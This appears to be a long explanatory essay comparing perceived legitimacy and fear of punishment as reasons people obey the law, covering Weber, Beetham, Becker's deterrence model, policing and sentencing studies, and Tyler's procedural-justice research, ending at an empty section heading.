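# Why people comply with law and rule: perceived legitimacy compared with fear of punishment

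## Different reasons for obeying the same rule

Compliance is behaviour that conforms to a rule or command, whatever the motive. Every government needs a great deal of it, and none can police every citizen all the time. Why people comply is an old question in political theory, and criminologists, psychologists and economists now work on it too. Most of their answers come down to fear of punishment, a belief that the ruler is entitled to obedience, or a willingness to do one's part because others are doing theirs. A government that wants more compliance should probably hire more inspectors if people obey mainly out of fear, but the money may do more good in the courts if they obey mainly out of a sense of obligation.

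A driver reaches a red light late at night, sees no other car and no police, and stops. *Rational legitimacy* (Indriðason and Kristinsson, 2018) uses a very similar example to illustrate voluntary compliance. But different drivers might stop for quite different reasons.

One driver stops because she suspects a hidden camera and does not want the fine. This is deterrence, which means compliance that comes from expecting punishment for breaking a rule. If she were convinced there was no camera, she would drive on. Researchers divide the expectation of punishment into certainty (how likely it is), severity (how harsh) and celerity (how swift). Indriðason and Kristinsson quote the economist Gary Becker's general version of this logic, in which a person offends if the expected utility of the offence is higher than what he could get by using his time and resources in some other way.

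Another driver stops because it is the law, and would stop even if she were certain that nobody would know. She feels a duty to obey, which is an obligation to follow an authority's rules regardless of any sanction. This duty is easily confused with personal morality. A driver who stops because running red lights kills people is following her own conscience, which in this case matches the traffic code. She may ignore a rule she thinks is pointless, such as one requiring a permit for a garden shed, while the driver who feels a duty to obey would apply for the permit.

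Drivers can also stop out of habit, without thinking. Some stop because everyone in town does, and would start driving through if their neighbours did. The political scientist Margaret Levi built a theory of taxation and conscription around a related attitude she calls quasi-voluntary compliance, which means willingly obeying a legally enforceable demand on condition that the ruler keeps its promises and others also comply. A driver may also despise the rule and the people who wrote it, but stop because sheLong ago gave up hope of anything different. This is resigned obedience, also called "dull compulsion" in the literature, which means obeying because no alternative seems available.

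A film of the junction would show the same thing every time.

### Belief in a right to rule

The German sociologist Max Weber is the usual starting point for separating these cases. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. This definition doesn't depend on why people obey, so a state has power over all of the drivers. Authority is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber held that every system of authority rests on a belief that lends prestige to the people in charge. The belief may be in tradition, a leader's personal charisma, or the legality of the order.

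Social scientists now use the term "perceived legitimacy" for the belief that an authority is entitled to obedience. It differs from normative legitimacy, which is the actual moral right to rule. Philosophers disagree about what confers that right. John Locke's test was mainly whether people had consented to the government. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is justified where people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. Neither test depends on the ruler's popularity, so a population may revere a ruler who has no right to its obedience or despise one who does.

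Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, caution that a legitimate government will not necessarily use its power for the good of the nation or of humanity, and that governments often draw on legitimacy to win support for "morally dubious practices". They add that legitimacy implies only that the populace acquiesces, which is looser than their own definition of it as a sense of obligation. A driver who obeys the law out of resignation also acquiesces, so only the stricter definition distinguishes her from one who obeys out of duty.

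In a passage that Indriðason and Kristinsson reproduce, Weber warned that individuals and whole groups may fake loyalty for opportunistic reasons or obey out of material self-interest. People may also submit "from individual weakness and helplessness because there is no acceptable alternative". He also thought that motives could be mixed. Even in a strict relationship of duty, he wrote, a subordinate normally needs at least some interest of his own in obeying.

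The political theorist David Beetham thinks Weber's definition of legitimacy has done great damage. He objects that if legitimacy is just belief in legitimacy, rulers can manufacture it, and poor public relations must explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he instead asks whether people could justify a system of power by the beliefs they already hold. He sets three conditions for legitimacy, which can each be met to varying degrees and fail in different ways.

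| Condition | How it fails | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers acquire and use power according to established rules | Illegitimacy | A coup d'état |
| Beliefs common to rulers and ruled justify those rules | Legitimacy deficit | Hereditary rule after people stop believing in superior birth |
| Subordinates show consent through actions that their society recognises, such as an oath or a vote | Delegitimation | Mass non-cooperation or open disobedience |

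He gives the example of Britain's first-past-the-post electoral system, which he argues was losing legitimacy because its results had drifted further from the votes people cast, while the public's belief in fair representation had not changed. Its legitimacy weakened before people publicly acknowledged it, so an opinion poll on whether the system was legitimate could have missed the change.

Beetham's concept is therefore distinct from both perceived and normative legitimacy. It is a judgement about how well a system of power fits the beliefs of the society under it. This is useful for predicting trouble but less useful for explaining why the driver stops, since a society may have excellent grounds for obedience that play no part in a particular person's decision. Beetham accepts that people may take an oath or vote purely out of self-interest, but he thinks the act still creates a commitment.

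The psychologist Tom Tyler traces much of the felt duty to obey to procedural justice, which is fairness in how authorities make decisions and treat people. Authorities are fair in this sense when they give people a voice, apply rules neutrally, show respect and act from trustworthy motives. In *Beyond Procedural Justice*, Bottoms and Tankebe condense this to two elements, the quality of decision-making procedures and the fairness of officials' personal treatment of citizens. They also criticise researchers for studying the people subject to power and largely neglecting those who hold it, although legitimacy involves both.

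### Working back from behaviour to motive

People who reject a government's authority may still obey it under threat. Indriðason and Kristinsson point out that people who accept its authority may also break its rules when they benefit from doing so. Someone can cheat on a tax they think is fair, for example. A high rate of compliance is therefore not a measure of legitimacy. Some researchers have used tax compliance, voter turnout or the absence of violence as measures of legitimacy, which makes it hard to find out whether legitimacy affects any of those things.

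The obvious way to find out why people obey a rule is to ask them. Levi and colleagues analysed interviews with 23,151 people in 18 African countries, using questions about willingness to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. In their model, this sense of obligation ("value-based legitimacy") leads to actual compliance ("behavioral legitimacy"). But the questions measure only willingness, and someone who fears the government also has a reason to give the interviewer a safe answer.

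Feldman (2025), in *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, notes that people often comply for several reasons at once and that outsiders can hardly observe which one dominates. He therefore largely gives up on trying to identify people's motives and defines voluntary compliance as compliance without state coercion. He concedes that this definition includes some behaviour that is not truly voluntary.

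How people behave when nobody can punish them is better evidence. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) had each participant move a circle on a computer screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. Participants started with 20 money units, worth one dollar, and lost a unit every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. Participants were told that the rule was to wait for green, and also that the fastest route earned the most money. They acted alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt nobody.

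In the traffic-light experiment, 70% of participants followed the rule and waited, although this cost them about half of what they could have earned. The figure fell to 58% when the researchers used quiz questions beforehand to make sure that participants understood the payoffs. There was no fine, so fear of one cannot explain the waiting. Driving habits probably explain little of it either, because 60% waited in an abstract version that replaced the traffic light with a cross above a grey waiting area.

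To separate duty from expectations about other people, Gächter and colleagues had further participants choose what to do at each of several levels of compliance by others. Of these participants, 28.5% said they would follow the rule when hardly anyone else did, and 56% said they would when most others did. Across these experiments, about 23% conformed regardless of what others did or thought, and roughly 30% conformed only once enough others did. Gächter and colleagues treat the 23% as a lower bound on respect for rules in their data.

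This lower bound comes from an unusual rule. The stakes were under a dollar, the participants were mostly American online workers, and the authority was an experimenter they would never meet. Some participants may simply have wanted to do what the experimenter asked. The researchers reply that this is what they meant to study, since rules make demands. That seems fair, but respecting an arbitrary instruction is different from believing that a state has the right to rule. The experiment establishes that a good deal of compliance remains without fear of punishment, but not that legitimacy produces it.

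A later part of the same study shows how misleading it can be to look only at behaviour under enforcement. In a new baseline group, 55% waited. In a second group, where breaking the rule also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61% waited. When rule-breakers also faced a 10% chance of losing all their money from the task, 62% waited, and when that chance was 90%, 78% did. Someone who saw only the last group might attribute all of its compliance to the penalty, but raising the chance from 10% to 90% increased compliance by about 16 points. Because each group consisted of different people, the results can't show which individuals waited out of fear.

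Another clue to why people obey a rule is whether they also cooperate, meaning that they help an authority in ways no rule compels, such as by reporting a crime. Fear of punishment tends to produce only the minimum a rule requires, because people are punished only for doing less. Beetham gives the example of a teacher whose pupils see no value in education, and who spends the lesson keeping order and gets little teaching done. Workers under a distrusted regime follow the rulebook to the letter and feign incompetence. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, uses a separate term, contingent consent, for volunteering when a government asks for something it does not legally require, such as military service. Cooperation is evidence that fear of the law is not the only motive, but it is not conclusive evidence of perceived legitimacy, since people also report crimes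 for a reward or to settle a score with a neighbour.

People who obey for different reasons also behave differently after enforcement stops. A deterred driver starts running lights as soon as she is sure the cameras are gone. A driver who stops out of duty keeps stopping, but so, for a while, does one who stops out of habit, so observing them the following week would not distinguish the two. Drivers who go by what others do keep stopping until they see enough violations. In the screen experiment, seeing a single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered compliance by about eight percentage points. Still, 55% waited after watching all six others break the rule, compared with 77% of those who saw nobody.

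Withdrawing enforcement is an imperfect test of why people comply, because the enforcement may have changed their motives. Crowding out occurs when a reward or punishment weakens an inner motive to comply. If this happens, drivers in a city that takes down its traffic cameras could be less willing to stop than they were before the cameras went up, and the city would underestimate how strong their sense of duty once was.

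### The claims about cost and duration

Scholars often argue that legitimacy costs less to sustain than punishment and lasts longer. On cost, Levi and colleagues argue that governments without legitimacy must spend more on monitoring and enforcement, and that those which rule mainly by coercion spend enormous sums on watching, rewarding and punishing people. On durability, Weber, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, thought that faith in a social order produces more stable patterns of behaviour than self-interest or habit does. Beetham's explanation is that a regime without legitimacy has only force to defend it, and can collapse very quickly once people believe that the rulers have lost the will to use it. Feldman reports both claims as standard arguments for intrinsic motivation, but is sceptical that such motivation reliably predicts compliance.

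Both claims are comparative, so they need evidence about both methods. Showing that secret police are expensive does not show that legitimacy is cheaper. On Levi's account, a government that wants to seem trustworthy has to keep its promises, decide fairly and deliver services, and it also has to show that it can punish free-riders. Beetham adds that legitimate rulers have to stay within the limits of their own rules, and so forgo things that they could otherwise take. This loss does not appear in any budget. A fair comparison would examine what each method requires of a government to achieve the same level of compliance with the same rule. Nearly every government uses both, so the practical question is often which method would increase compliance more with additional spending.

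A regime that rules by fear for forty years is evidence against the claim about duration only if legitimate regimes would have lasted longer under similar pressure. Beetham distinguishes longevity from stability, which he defines as the ability to withstand shocks and failures. A government that has never faced a serious crisis may have lasted a long time without being stable. He also complains that many political scientists confuse legitimacy with stability. Anyone who infers legitimacy from survival will find that legitimate regimes survive, whether or not legitimacy helped them do so.

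Neither claim has to hold everywhere. Beetham himself acknowledges that slave-owners with a steady supply of replacements, and early industrial employers with an unlimited pool of unskilled labour, got the work they wanted from people who did not see them as at all legitimate.

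## How the threat of punishment produces compliance

A threat of punishment has to work through several steps to change behavior. When a city hires police officers or installs cameras, it changes the real chance of catching an offender. People then form a belief about that chance, which may be accurate or badly wrong. If nobody noticed that a city had doubled its patrols, the extra patrols would deter nobody. Finally, people weigh the risk they perceive against what they would gain by breaking the rule. Paternoster, in *How much do we really know about criminal deterrence?*, argues that deterrence needs every one of these steps, and that this is one reason researchers find its effect so hard to isolate.

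### Weighing the gain against the risk

Gary Becker's economic model of crime, published in 1968, describes how a person does this weighing. In the simple version that Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, set out, a potential offender compares obeying the law with a gamble. There is a probability *p* that he offends and suffers the punishment, and a probability 1 − *p* that he offends and gets away with it. He offends if

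*p* × U(punished) + (1 − *p*) × U(unpunished) > U(obeying)

where U is the utility, or personal value, of each outcome. Suppose that he keeps the gain *G* from the offence either way, that punishment costs him *S*, and that obeying is worth zero. The left-hand side becomes *p*(*G* − *S*) + (1 − *p*)*G*, which simplifies to *G* − *pS*. So he breaks the rule when

*G* > *p* × *S*

or in words, when the gain exceeds the chance of punishment times its severity.

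Suppose parking costs $10, the fine for not paying is $100, and inspectors catch 5% of the drivers who don't pay. The expected fine is $5, so a driver who cares only about money parks without paying. If inspectors caught 15%, the expected fine would be $15 and she would pay for parking. She would also pay if inspectors still caught 5% but the fine rose to $300, since the expected fine would again be $15.

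Certainty and severity are therefore interchangeable for a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result. A 1% chance of a $1,500 fine would deter this driver just as well. Inspectors need salaries, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a government that believed this would catch few people and punish them heavily.

Durlauf and Nagin show that risk aversion strengthens the case for heavy punishment. A 10% chance of ten years in prison and a 50% chance of two years both average one year, but the ten-year gamble is more frightening if each extra year is worse than the one before. Becker reasoned this way to conclude that the best policy combines a low probability of punishment with long sentences.

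Most of the evidence suggests that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. Impatience is one of several plausible reasons. If an offender counts every year after the second as only half a year, a ten-year sentence feels like six years to him. A 10% chance of that sentence then counts as 0.6 of a year, while a 50% chance of a two-year sentence counts as a full year.

Arrest also harms people in ways that don't depend on the sentence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin writes in *Deterrence* that censure by friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing may far exceed the formal penalty. The criminologists Kirk Williams and Richard Hawkins called this part of deterrence "fear of arrest". Suppose a shoplifter faces a $100 fine, but an arrest would also cost him $900 in lost work and embarrassment. With a 5% chance of arrest, his expected cost is $50. Doubling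 the chance of arrest raises it to $100, while doubling the fine raises it only to $55.

The informal consequences of arrest don't affect everyone equally. As Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) notes, repeat offenders already bear the stigma of a criminal label, so another arrest presumably frightens them less. In *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, Nagin (1998) worried about a similar effect across whole communities, because a criminal record can isolate people only if it is fairly rare. A policy that gives a large part of the population criminal records may deter crime for a while but then erode the stigma it relied on.

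The US National Institute of Justice attributes the weak effect of harsher penalties partly to how little offenders know about them. A potential burglar will probably never read the sentencing statute, but he can see a police officer on the street.

Harsher penalties can also lower the chance of punishment. Judges and juries who think a penalty is excessive may refuse to convict guilty defendants, and Nagin reports that H. Laurence Ross found this was a common reason tougher drunk-driving penalties failed. Prosecutors can use plea bargains to get around mandatory minimum sentences. A legislature that triples the statutory sentence may not triple *p* × *S*, because *p* falls at the same time.

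Researchers know least about celerity, the speed of punishment. Nagin explains that it is hard to measure and that it is unclear, even in theory, what effect faster punishment should have. People would generally rather pay a fine later than sooner, but a person facing prison may reasonably want to get it over with, so delay makes the punishment worse. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks celerity between certainty and severity in its influence on behaviour.

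### More police and longer sentences

Comparing places with different levels of punishment can't settle how well punishment deters crime, because crime itself affects punishment. For example, when a surge of offences overwhelms the courts, fewer offenders may go to prison.

Errors in recording crime can make punishment appear to deter crime when it doesn't. Early studies measured the certainty of punishment as prison admissions divided by recorded crimes. Suppose two identical cities each have 1,000 crimes and 100 prison admissions. One records every crime, so the chance of prison appears to be 10%. The other records only 500, so its crime rate appears half as high and its chance of prison appears to be 20%. A researcher comparing them would conclude that doubling the chance of prison halves crime. Durlauf and Nagin list this measurement problem among the main flaws of research from the 1960s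 and 1970s.

Researchers therefore prefer cases where police presence changed for reasons unrelated to crime. Nagin describes a study in which Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok examined the terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., after the attacks of September 2001. They used daily police reports from March 2002 to July 2003, when the national alert level rose from yellow to orange and fell back four times. Police presence around the Mall increased by about 50% during the high alerts, although that figure rests on anecdotal evidence. Crime there fell by a statistically significant amount.

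This design deals with the problem of cause and effect, because crime in Washington did not determine the alert level. It also makes deterrence a more likely explanation than incapacitation, which means preventing crime by locking offenders up. Officers could hardly have imprisoned enough people to lower crime each time an alert began and then released them when it ended.

Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd ran a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, where 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. They roughly doubled patrols at some of these hot spots and compared them with others. Crime calls fell by between 6% and 13%. A later review of nine evaluations of hot-spots policing found that seven showed significant reductions in crime, and found no evidence that much crime had moved to neighbouring areas.

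*The Effect of Police on Crime* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2013) uses data on medium and large US cities from 1960 to 2010 to estimate how the number of police affects citywide crime. Chalfin and McCrary corrected for errors in police counts, which they consider a bigger obstacle to accurate estimates than the influence of crime on hiring. They estimate an elasticity of roughly −0.5, meaning that 10% more police reduce the total cost of crime by about 5%. The effect was larger for violent crime than for property crime. McCrary (2018) cautions that estimates like this are short-run, and that measuring the long-run effect would take much stronger assumptions. Some of the estimated effect may also come from incapacitation rather than deterrence.

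Nagin thinks that police deter mainly as "sentinels", by being visible where someone might otherwise commit a crime, and much less by catching people afterwards. Studies found that responding faster to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the offender has left. If Nagin is right, arrests per reported crime are a poor measure of the risk that offenders face, because they leave out cases such as a burglar who sees a patrol car and goes home.

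The evidence that longer sentences deter crime is much weaker. The best natural experiment comes from Florida, where offenders move from the juvenile courts to the adult courts at 18 and the expected punishment for most crimes rises sharply. David Lee and Justin McCrary checked individual criminal histories for a sudden drop in offending at the eighteenth birthday. People a week either side of that birthday differ very little apart from the penalty they face. Lee and McCrary found a very small drop that was far from statistically significant.

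Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young Americans to test whether teenagers know that the penalties change. Young men did notice the change. Their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of majority, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. However, 18-year-olds may be unusually short-sighted, and older offenders might respond more.

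California's "three strikes" law gives some support to that possibility. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people convicted of two serious felonies with people convicted of one who had also been tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offence. Only those with two strikes faced 25 years or more in prison for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower. The effect is real, but it took a very large increase in the threatened sentence to produce it, and Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the cost of the imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

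A study from Italy found a larger response. The government released many prisoners early, but those who reoffended would have to serve the rest of their original sentences. In figures reviewed by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, a 10% longer prospective sentence was associated with 7.4% fewer new convictions. However, among prisoners with the same original sentence, those with more time left to serve had also spent less time inside, so the same pattern would appear if prison itself makes people more likely to offend. *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* (Petrich, Pratt and colleagues, 2021) gives some support for this explanation. It combined 116 studies and found that custody either has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it, compared with penalties such as probation. Coefficient Giving's overall answer to how much the prospect of prison deters crime at current margins is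 "not much".

Severity still matters. Nagin also describes a randomised trial in which David Weisburd and colleagues tested ways of getting people to pay overdue court fines. The imminent threat of jail, even for a short period, was a powerful incentive. For the threat to work, people had to be nearly sure that jail would follow, but they also had to dislike jail, so a certain penalty of one dollar would not have had the same effect.

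Nagin reconciles these results by distinguishing absolute from marginal deterrence. Absolute deterrence is the effect of having a penalty rather than none, while marginal deterrence is the effect of changing an existing penalty. He argues that the longer sentences already are, the less deterrence is gained by lengthening them further. Going from no jail to a short stay may change behaviour a good deal, while going from 15 years to 20 may change almost nothing. His argument mostly concerns serious crime in the United States, where sentences are already long, so it doesn't rule out an effect from raising very light penalties.

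He also narrows the usual claim that certainty of punishment deters. The chance of punishment is the product of the chances that police catch the offender, prosecutors charge him, a court convicts him and the court imposes a sanction. Nearly all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the chance of being caught. Laws that make prison mandatory after conviction also increase certainty, but the research on policing isn't evidence that they deter anyone. The Florida study fits this narrower claim, because turning 18 raised both the likelihood and the severity of punishment but had little effect on offending.

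Reviewers agree more on this ranking than on the overall strength of the evidence for deterrence. Durlauf and Nagin call the evidence of substantial deterrent effects "overwhelming", and tentatively conclude that moving money from prisons to policing could reduce crime without extra spending. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, call the evidence "mixed". They find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal work, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Paternoster accepts that there is probably some deterrent effect but considers the evidence "more than a little flimsy".

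### Beliefs about the risk

The studies of police and sentences mostly compare a policy with the crime rate, without examining the steps in between. Nagin complained in 1998 that researchers were treating the link from policy to perceptions of punishment as a "black box". Other researchers ask individuals how likely they think punishment is, then check whether those who expect it break fewer rules.

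People who see a higher risk of punishment usually comply more, although the relationship is weak. Tyler reports that Paternoster judged the connection between perceived risk and offending to be "modest to negligible". He also cites *Drugs and the Law*, MacCoun's 1993 psychological analysis of drug prohibition, in which differences in people's estimates of the risk explained about 5% of the variance in drug use. Tyler accepts that deterrence often reduces crime, but thinks that politicians and the public expect too much of it.

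Tyler also attributes to Paternoster the idea that the risk of punishment has little or no effect until its likelihood reaches around 30%. If so, the parking inspectors would achieve little or nothing by raising the chance of a fine from 5% to 15%, although Becker's formula implies otherwise. They would do better to concentrate on a few streets and push the chance above the threshold there. This may partly explain why hot-spots policing works.

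In the traffic-light experiment by Gächter and colleagues, a 90% chance of a penalty clearly raised compliance and a 10% chance hardly did. This is consistent with a threshold below which the risk of punishment has little effect, but an experiment with two levels of risk can't show that a threshold exists or locate it.

There is also a theoretical argument against a threshold. According to Mapping Ignorance, Durlauf and Nagin suggest that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. If so, a small increase in a very low perceived risk could have a large effect on behaviour, whereas a 30% threshold would mean roughly the opposite. Each idea could be true of different people, or of the same person depending on whether he has noticed the risk. The 30% figure is best read as a rough suggestion.

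A more serious problem is that people's beliefs may have little to do with the actual risk. Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, cite several studies that found no relationship between objective and perceived risk. They quote Paternoster, who called this one of the "dirty little secrets" of deterrence. Nagin and Robert Apel had set these studies aside because of problems with their methods. Pickett and Roche consider this premature, and object that Nagin's later work on policing assumes the link that the studies failed to find.

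More policing may deter people through immediate cues even if it doesn't change their general beliefs about the risk of arrest. Someone may have no idea what share of burglaries in his county end in arrest but still avoid a house with a patrol car outside. A survey about arrest rates wouldn't detect this. Hjalmarsson's results also suggest that people sometimes notice changes in the law, since the young men in her study revised their estimates in the right direction when the law began to treat them as adults. The immediate-cue explanation is still mostly conjecture, because the policing studies show that crime falls when more officers are present but don't measure what potential offenders were thinking.

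### Variance explained and the effect of a policy

The 5% effect of a modest increase in police is consistent with perceived risk explaining only 5% of the variance in drug use, because the two figures measure different things. The first is how much behaviour changes in response to a government policy, and the second is how well differences in perceived risk account for differences in behaviour between people.

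Perceived risk of arrest can explain little of the variance in offending and still have a large effect on how many people offend. Suppose half of a population thinks arrest is likely, and 10% of them offend. The other half thinks arrest is unlikely, and 27% of them offend. Perceived risk then explains just under 5% of the variance in who offends, because most people in both halves obey the law. But if the belief causes the difference, and a policy could persuade the second half that arrest is likely, the share of the whole population that offends would drop from 18.5% to 10%, a reduction of almost half.

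In an extreme case, perceived risk could explain no variance in compliance and still be the reason everyone complies. If every driver in a city is equally sure that there is a camera at a junction, their beliefs about the camera can't predict who stops there. The camera's effect on compliance would become measurable only if drivers stopped believing in it.

Surveys of the general public also include many people who would obey anyway. A driver who stops at red lights because it is the law will stop whether she thinks the risk of a fine is 2% or 80%. People like her weaken the overall relationship between perceived risk and behaviour, even if fear is decisive for a minority who are tempted. The kind of offence also matters. Tyler notes that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as burglary, but not for crimes that people commit in the heat of the moment.

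The weak relationship in surveys could also exaggerate the effect of fear. People may learn that the risk is low by breaking the law and getting away with it. Those who expect arrest may also be more conscientious, or have more to lose. In the example above, changing the beliefs of the second group might then reduce offending by much less than half. We can't distinguish these possibilities from surveys alone, so experiments and abrupt changes in policing are better evidence about policy.

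A study of extra patrols measures marginal deterrence, not how much of a society's existing compliance depends on fear. Nagin believes that the criminal justice system as a whole deters a great deal of crime, but points out that knowing this is of limited use to a government choosing between specific policies. An average across many cities may also be a poor guide to any one of them, since the effect of more officers depends on where they go and what they do. Some effects fade, as when drivers find out that a well-publicised crackdown on drunk driving has not made arrest very likely.

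Tyler argues that legitimacy influences compliance more than deterrence does, based on research comparing how strongly each is related to people's behaviour. But perceived legitimacy could be the better predictor because people disagree more about whether the police deserve obedience than about the chance of arrest. To find out whether a government should try to increase legitimacy or fear of punishment, researchers would have to change each and measure the effect on compliance.

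## How fair treatment is said to create a duty to obey

Tyler's account of legitimacy starts with ordinary dealings between officials and the public. Suppose a police officer stops a driver for running a red light. If his behaviour seems fair to the driver, she becomes more inclined to believe that the police are entitled to obedience. That belief makes her more likely to obey the law later, when no officer is near, and more willing to help the police. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, offer this model as a supplement to deterrence, which they think authorities too often rely on alone.

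Any step between courteous treatment and compliance can fail. A driver may find a courteous officer unfair because he ignored another car that did the same thing. She may think he was fair and still distrust the police as an institution. Or she may fully accept their authority and still run a red light because she is late. Evidence that fair treatment goes with legitimacy therefore does not show that legitimacy goes with compliance, and the two links differ greatly in strength.

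In his 2009 lecture *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, Tyler explains why the police need more than immediate obedience. People often go back to what they were doing once the officer leaves, so the police must deal with the same problem again. The police also depend on residents' cooperation, for example in neighbourhood watches.

A sense of obligation can also be dangerous. Tyler cites Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton's observation that people who accept an authority's right to decide may stop applying their normal moral principles to its orders. A soldier could carry out a wrongful order out of the same sense of obligation that leads a driver to accept a fair fine.

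### The four parts of procedural justice

Tyler, in *Obeying the Law in America*, says that people may weigh eight or more considerations when they judge a legal procedure, but four usually matter most. They want a voice, so an officer who stops a driver for running a red light should let her explain herself before he writes the ticket. They want neutrality, so he should go by the facts and treat her like anyone else who ran the light. They want respect for their dignity and rights. They also want to trust the officer's motives, which they judge by whether he considers their needs and is honest with them. A driver who suspects that he has a quota to fill will doubt his motives even if he is polite.

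Procedural justice is separate from the size of the fine. An officer could do well or badly on all four counts, whether they impose the maximum penalty or let the driver off. Procedural justice also differs from lawfulness, since a courteous and even-handed officer can still make an unlawful stop.

Tyler reports that people's ethnicity, gender and social status do not affect their idea of what makes a procedure fair, whereas groups often disagree about which outcomes are fair. He therefore thinks fair procedures could help settle disputes between groups. But groups with the same idea of fair procedure can still disagree about whether the police act fairly, and Tyler notes that many members of American minorities have little trust in the police and courts.

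### Control and standing

In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker proposed an explanation for why people care so much about procedure, based on research into how people judge trials. A litigant who takes a dispute to court gives up control of the decision, but she keeps some influence over it if she can present evidence and arguments. In this theory, people value having a say because it improves their chance of a good result. Tyler (1990), in *Why People Obey the Law*, calls this an instrumental view of procedural justice.

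E. Allan Lind and Tyler offered a different explanation in 1988. Police officers and judges represent the community, so people infer their standing in it from how these officials treat them. An officer who insults a driver gives her reason to think her community has little respect for her, while one who listens treats her as a member whose views count. This explains why people care about courtesy even though it gives them no control.

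The two explanations make different predictions about someone who gets a good result without a hearing. If a voice is only a means to a good result, she should be satisfied. Tyler interviewed people in this position at a Chicago traffic court, where judges often dismissed minor cases if the driver turned up, because they assumed that coming to court was punishment enough. The drivers paid no fine and got no record, but Tyler consistently found them angry. They had wanted to present their evidence and get a ruling on the merits of the ticket.

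Their anger counts against the control explanation, but not decisively. A driver who believes she is innocent may want a judge to acquit her, which is also an outcome. Some drivers may also have resented losing a morning over a case that nobody intended to hear.

Researchers later tested the standing explanation with a meta-analysis, pooling the results of 123 studies of policing with 200,966 participants. The correlation between perceived fairness and police legitimacy was 0.41, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Twenty-two samples also measured social identity, meaning how far people identify with the police or with a group that the police represent. Its correlation with legitimacy was 0.39. Each factor still predicted legitimacy when the researchers held the other constant.

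Lind and Tyler's original version, the group value model, implies that fairness matters more to people who identify strongly with the group, because they care more about its opinion of them. The researchers could test this in only 11 samples, and found no significant effect. A later version, the group engagement model, holds that fair treatment strengthens people's identification with the group, which leads them to support its authorities. Data from 19 samples fit this version, but the estimated effect through identity was 0.08, compared with 0.43 for the rest of the relationship between fairness and legitimacy. Identity would then account for only about 15% of the total, and only if fair treatment does change how people identify, which few studies have tested.

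The result also depends on how researchers measure identity. Identification with the police themselves had the strongest correlation with legitimacy, at 0.55. Some of this correlation may arise because the two measures overlap, since identifying with the police is close to supporting them.

### The Chicago study

Tyler's best-known evidence comes from a survey in Chicago. In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents for about 25 minutes each. A year later they reinterviewed a random subset of 804. Respondents reported how often they broke everyday laws, for example by speeding, littering or parking illegally. They also said whether they thought breaking these laws was wrong, how likely they were to be punished, and whether the police and courts deserved obedience and support.

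Tyler then found that personal morality had the strongest influence on compliance, followed by legitimacy and then perceived risk. Morality and legitimacy were each related to compliance independently of risk.

Tyler's focus on legitimacy doesn't make it the main reason people obey the law, though people often describe the study as if legitimacy had ranked first. The publisher of *Why People Obey the Law* advertises it with the claim that people obey primarily because they believe in respecting legitimate authority. Tyler's reason for the focus is sensible. Hamilton (1991) explains in a review of the book, *Understanding Legal Compliance*, that Tyler concentrates on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than personal morality. A police chief can train officers to listen, but can do little about whether residents think littering is wrong.

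Legitimacy probably matters most for rules that people see nothing wrong in breaking. Tyler gives drug use, software copying and parking violations as examples of behaviour that parts of the American public do not consider immoral. A driver who sees no harm in parking on a yellow line has only the risk of a fine and her respect for the law to stop her. People refrain from murder mainly because they think it is wrong, so few would start killing if they lost faith in the courts.

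The ranking is also an average over everyone in the sample. Tyler found in later work that people's estimates of risk affected their choices less when their values were important to them. Risk may therefore have a larger effect on people who lack such values, despite its low rank overall.

Surveys may also understate the effect of legitimacy on compliance. Tyler notes that nearly every American accepts a duty to obey even laws that seem mistaken. Because the belief is so common, it can do little to predict who complies, even if it leads many people to obey. In the same way, a traffic camera that every driver is sure of can't explain why some drivers speed and others don't.

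Tyler used the second round of interviews to check whether people whose attitudes had changed over the year had also changed their behaviour. He also used the survey to study the effect of personal dealings with the police and courts. For this he included only people with a stake in the outcome, which ruled out jurors, for example, and left 652 people from the first round and 291 from the second. He found that the fairness of the procedure was crucial to their view of the authorities' legitimacy, and that this fairness had more to do with matters such as the chance to express themselves than with the result.

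Hamilton considered the repeated interviews the study's great strength, but also the part most in need of replication. Several causal models can fit the same data equally well, and Tyler's most complex analyses relied on his smallest groups of respondents.

In their 2003 paper *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, Sunshine and Tyler extended the comparison with two surveys of New Yorkers. They compared legitimacy with three instrumental judgements: the risk of punishment, how well the police fought crime, and whether the police distributed their services fairly. They studied cooperation and support for giving the police more power as well as compliance. Legitimacy strongly influenced how people responded to the police, and the fairness of police procedures was its most important source.

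### The strength of each link

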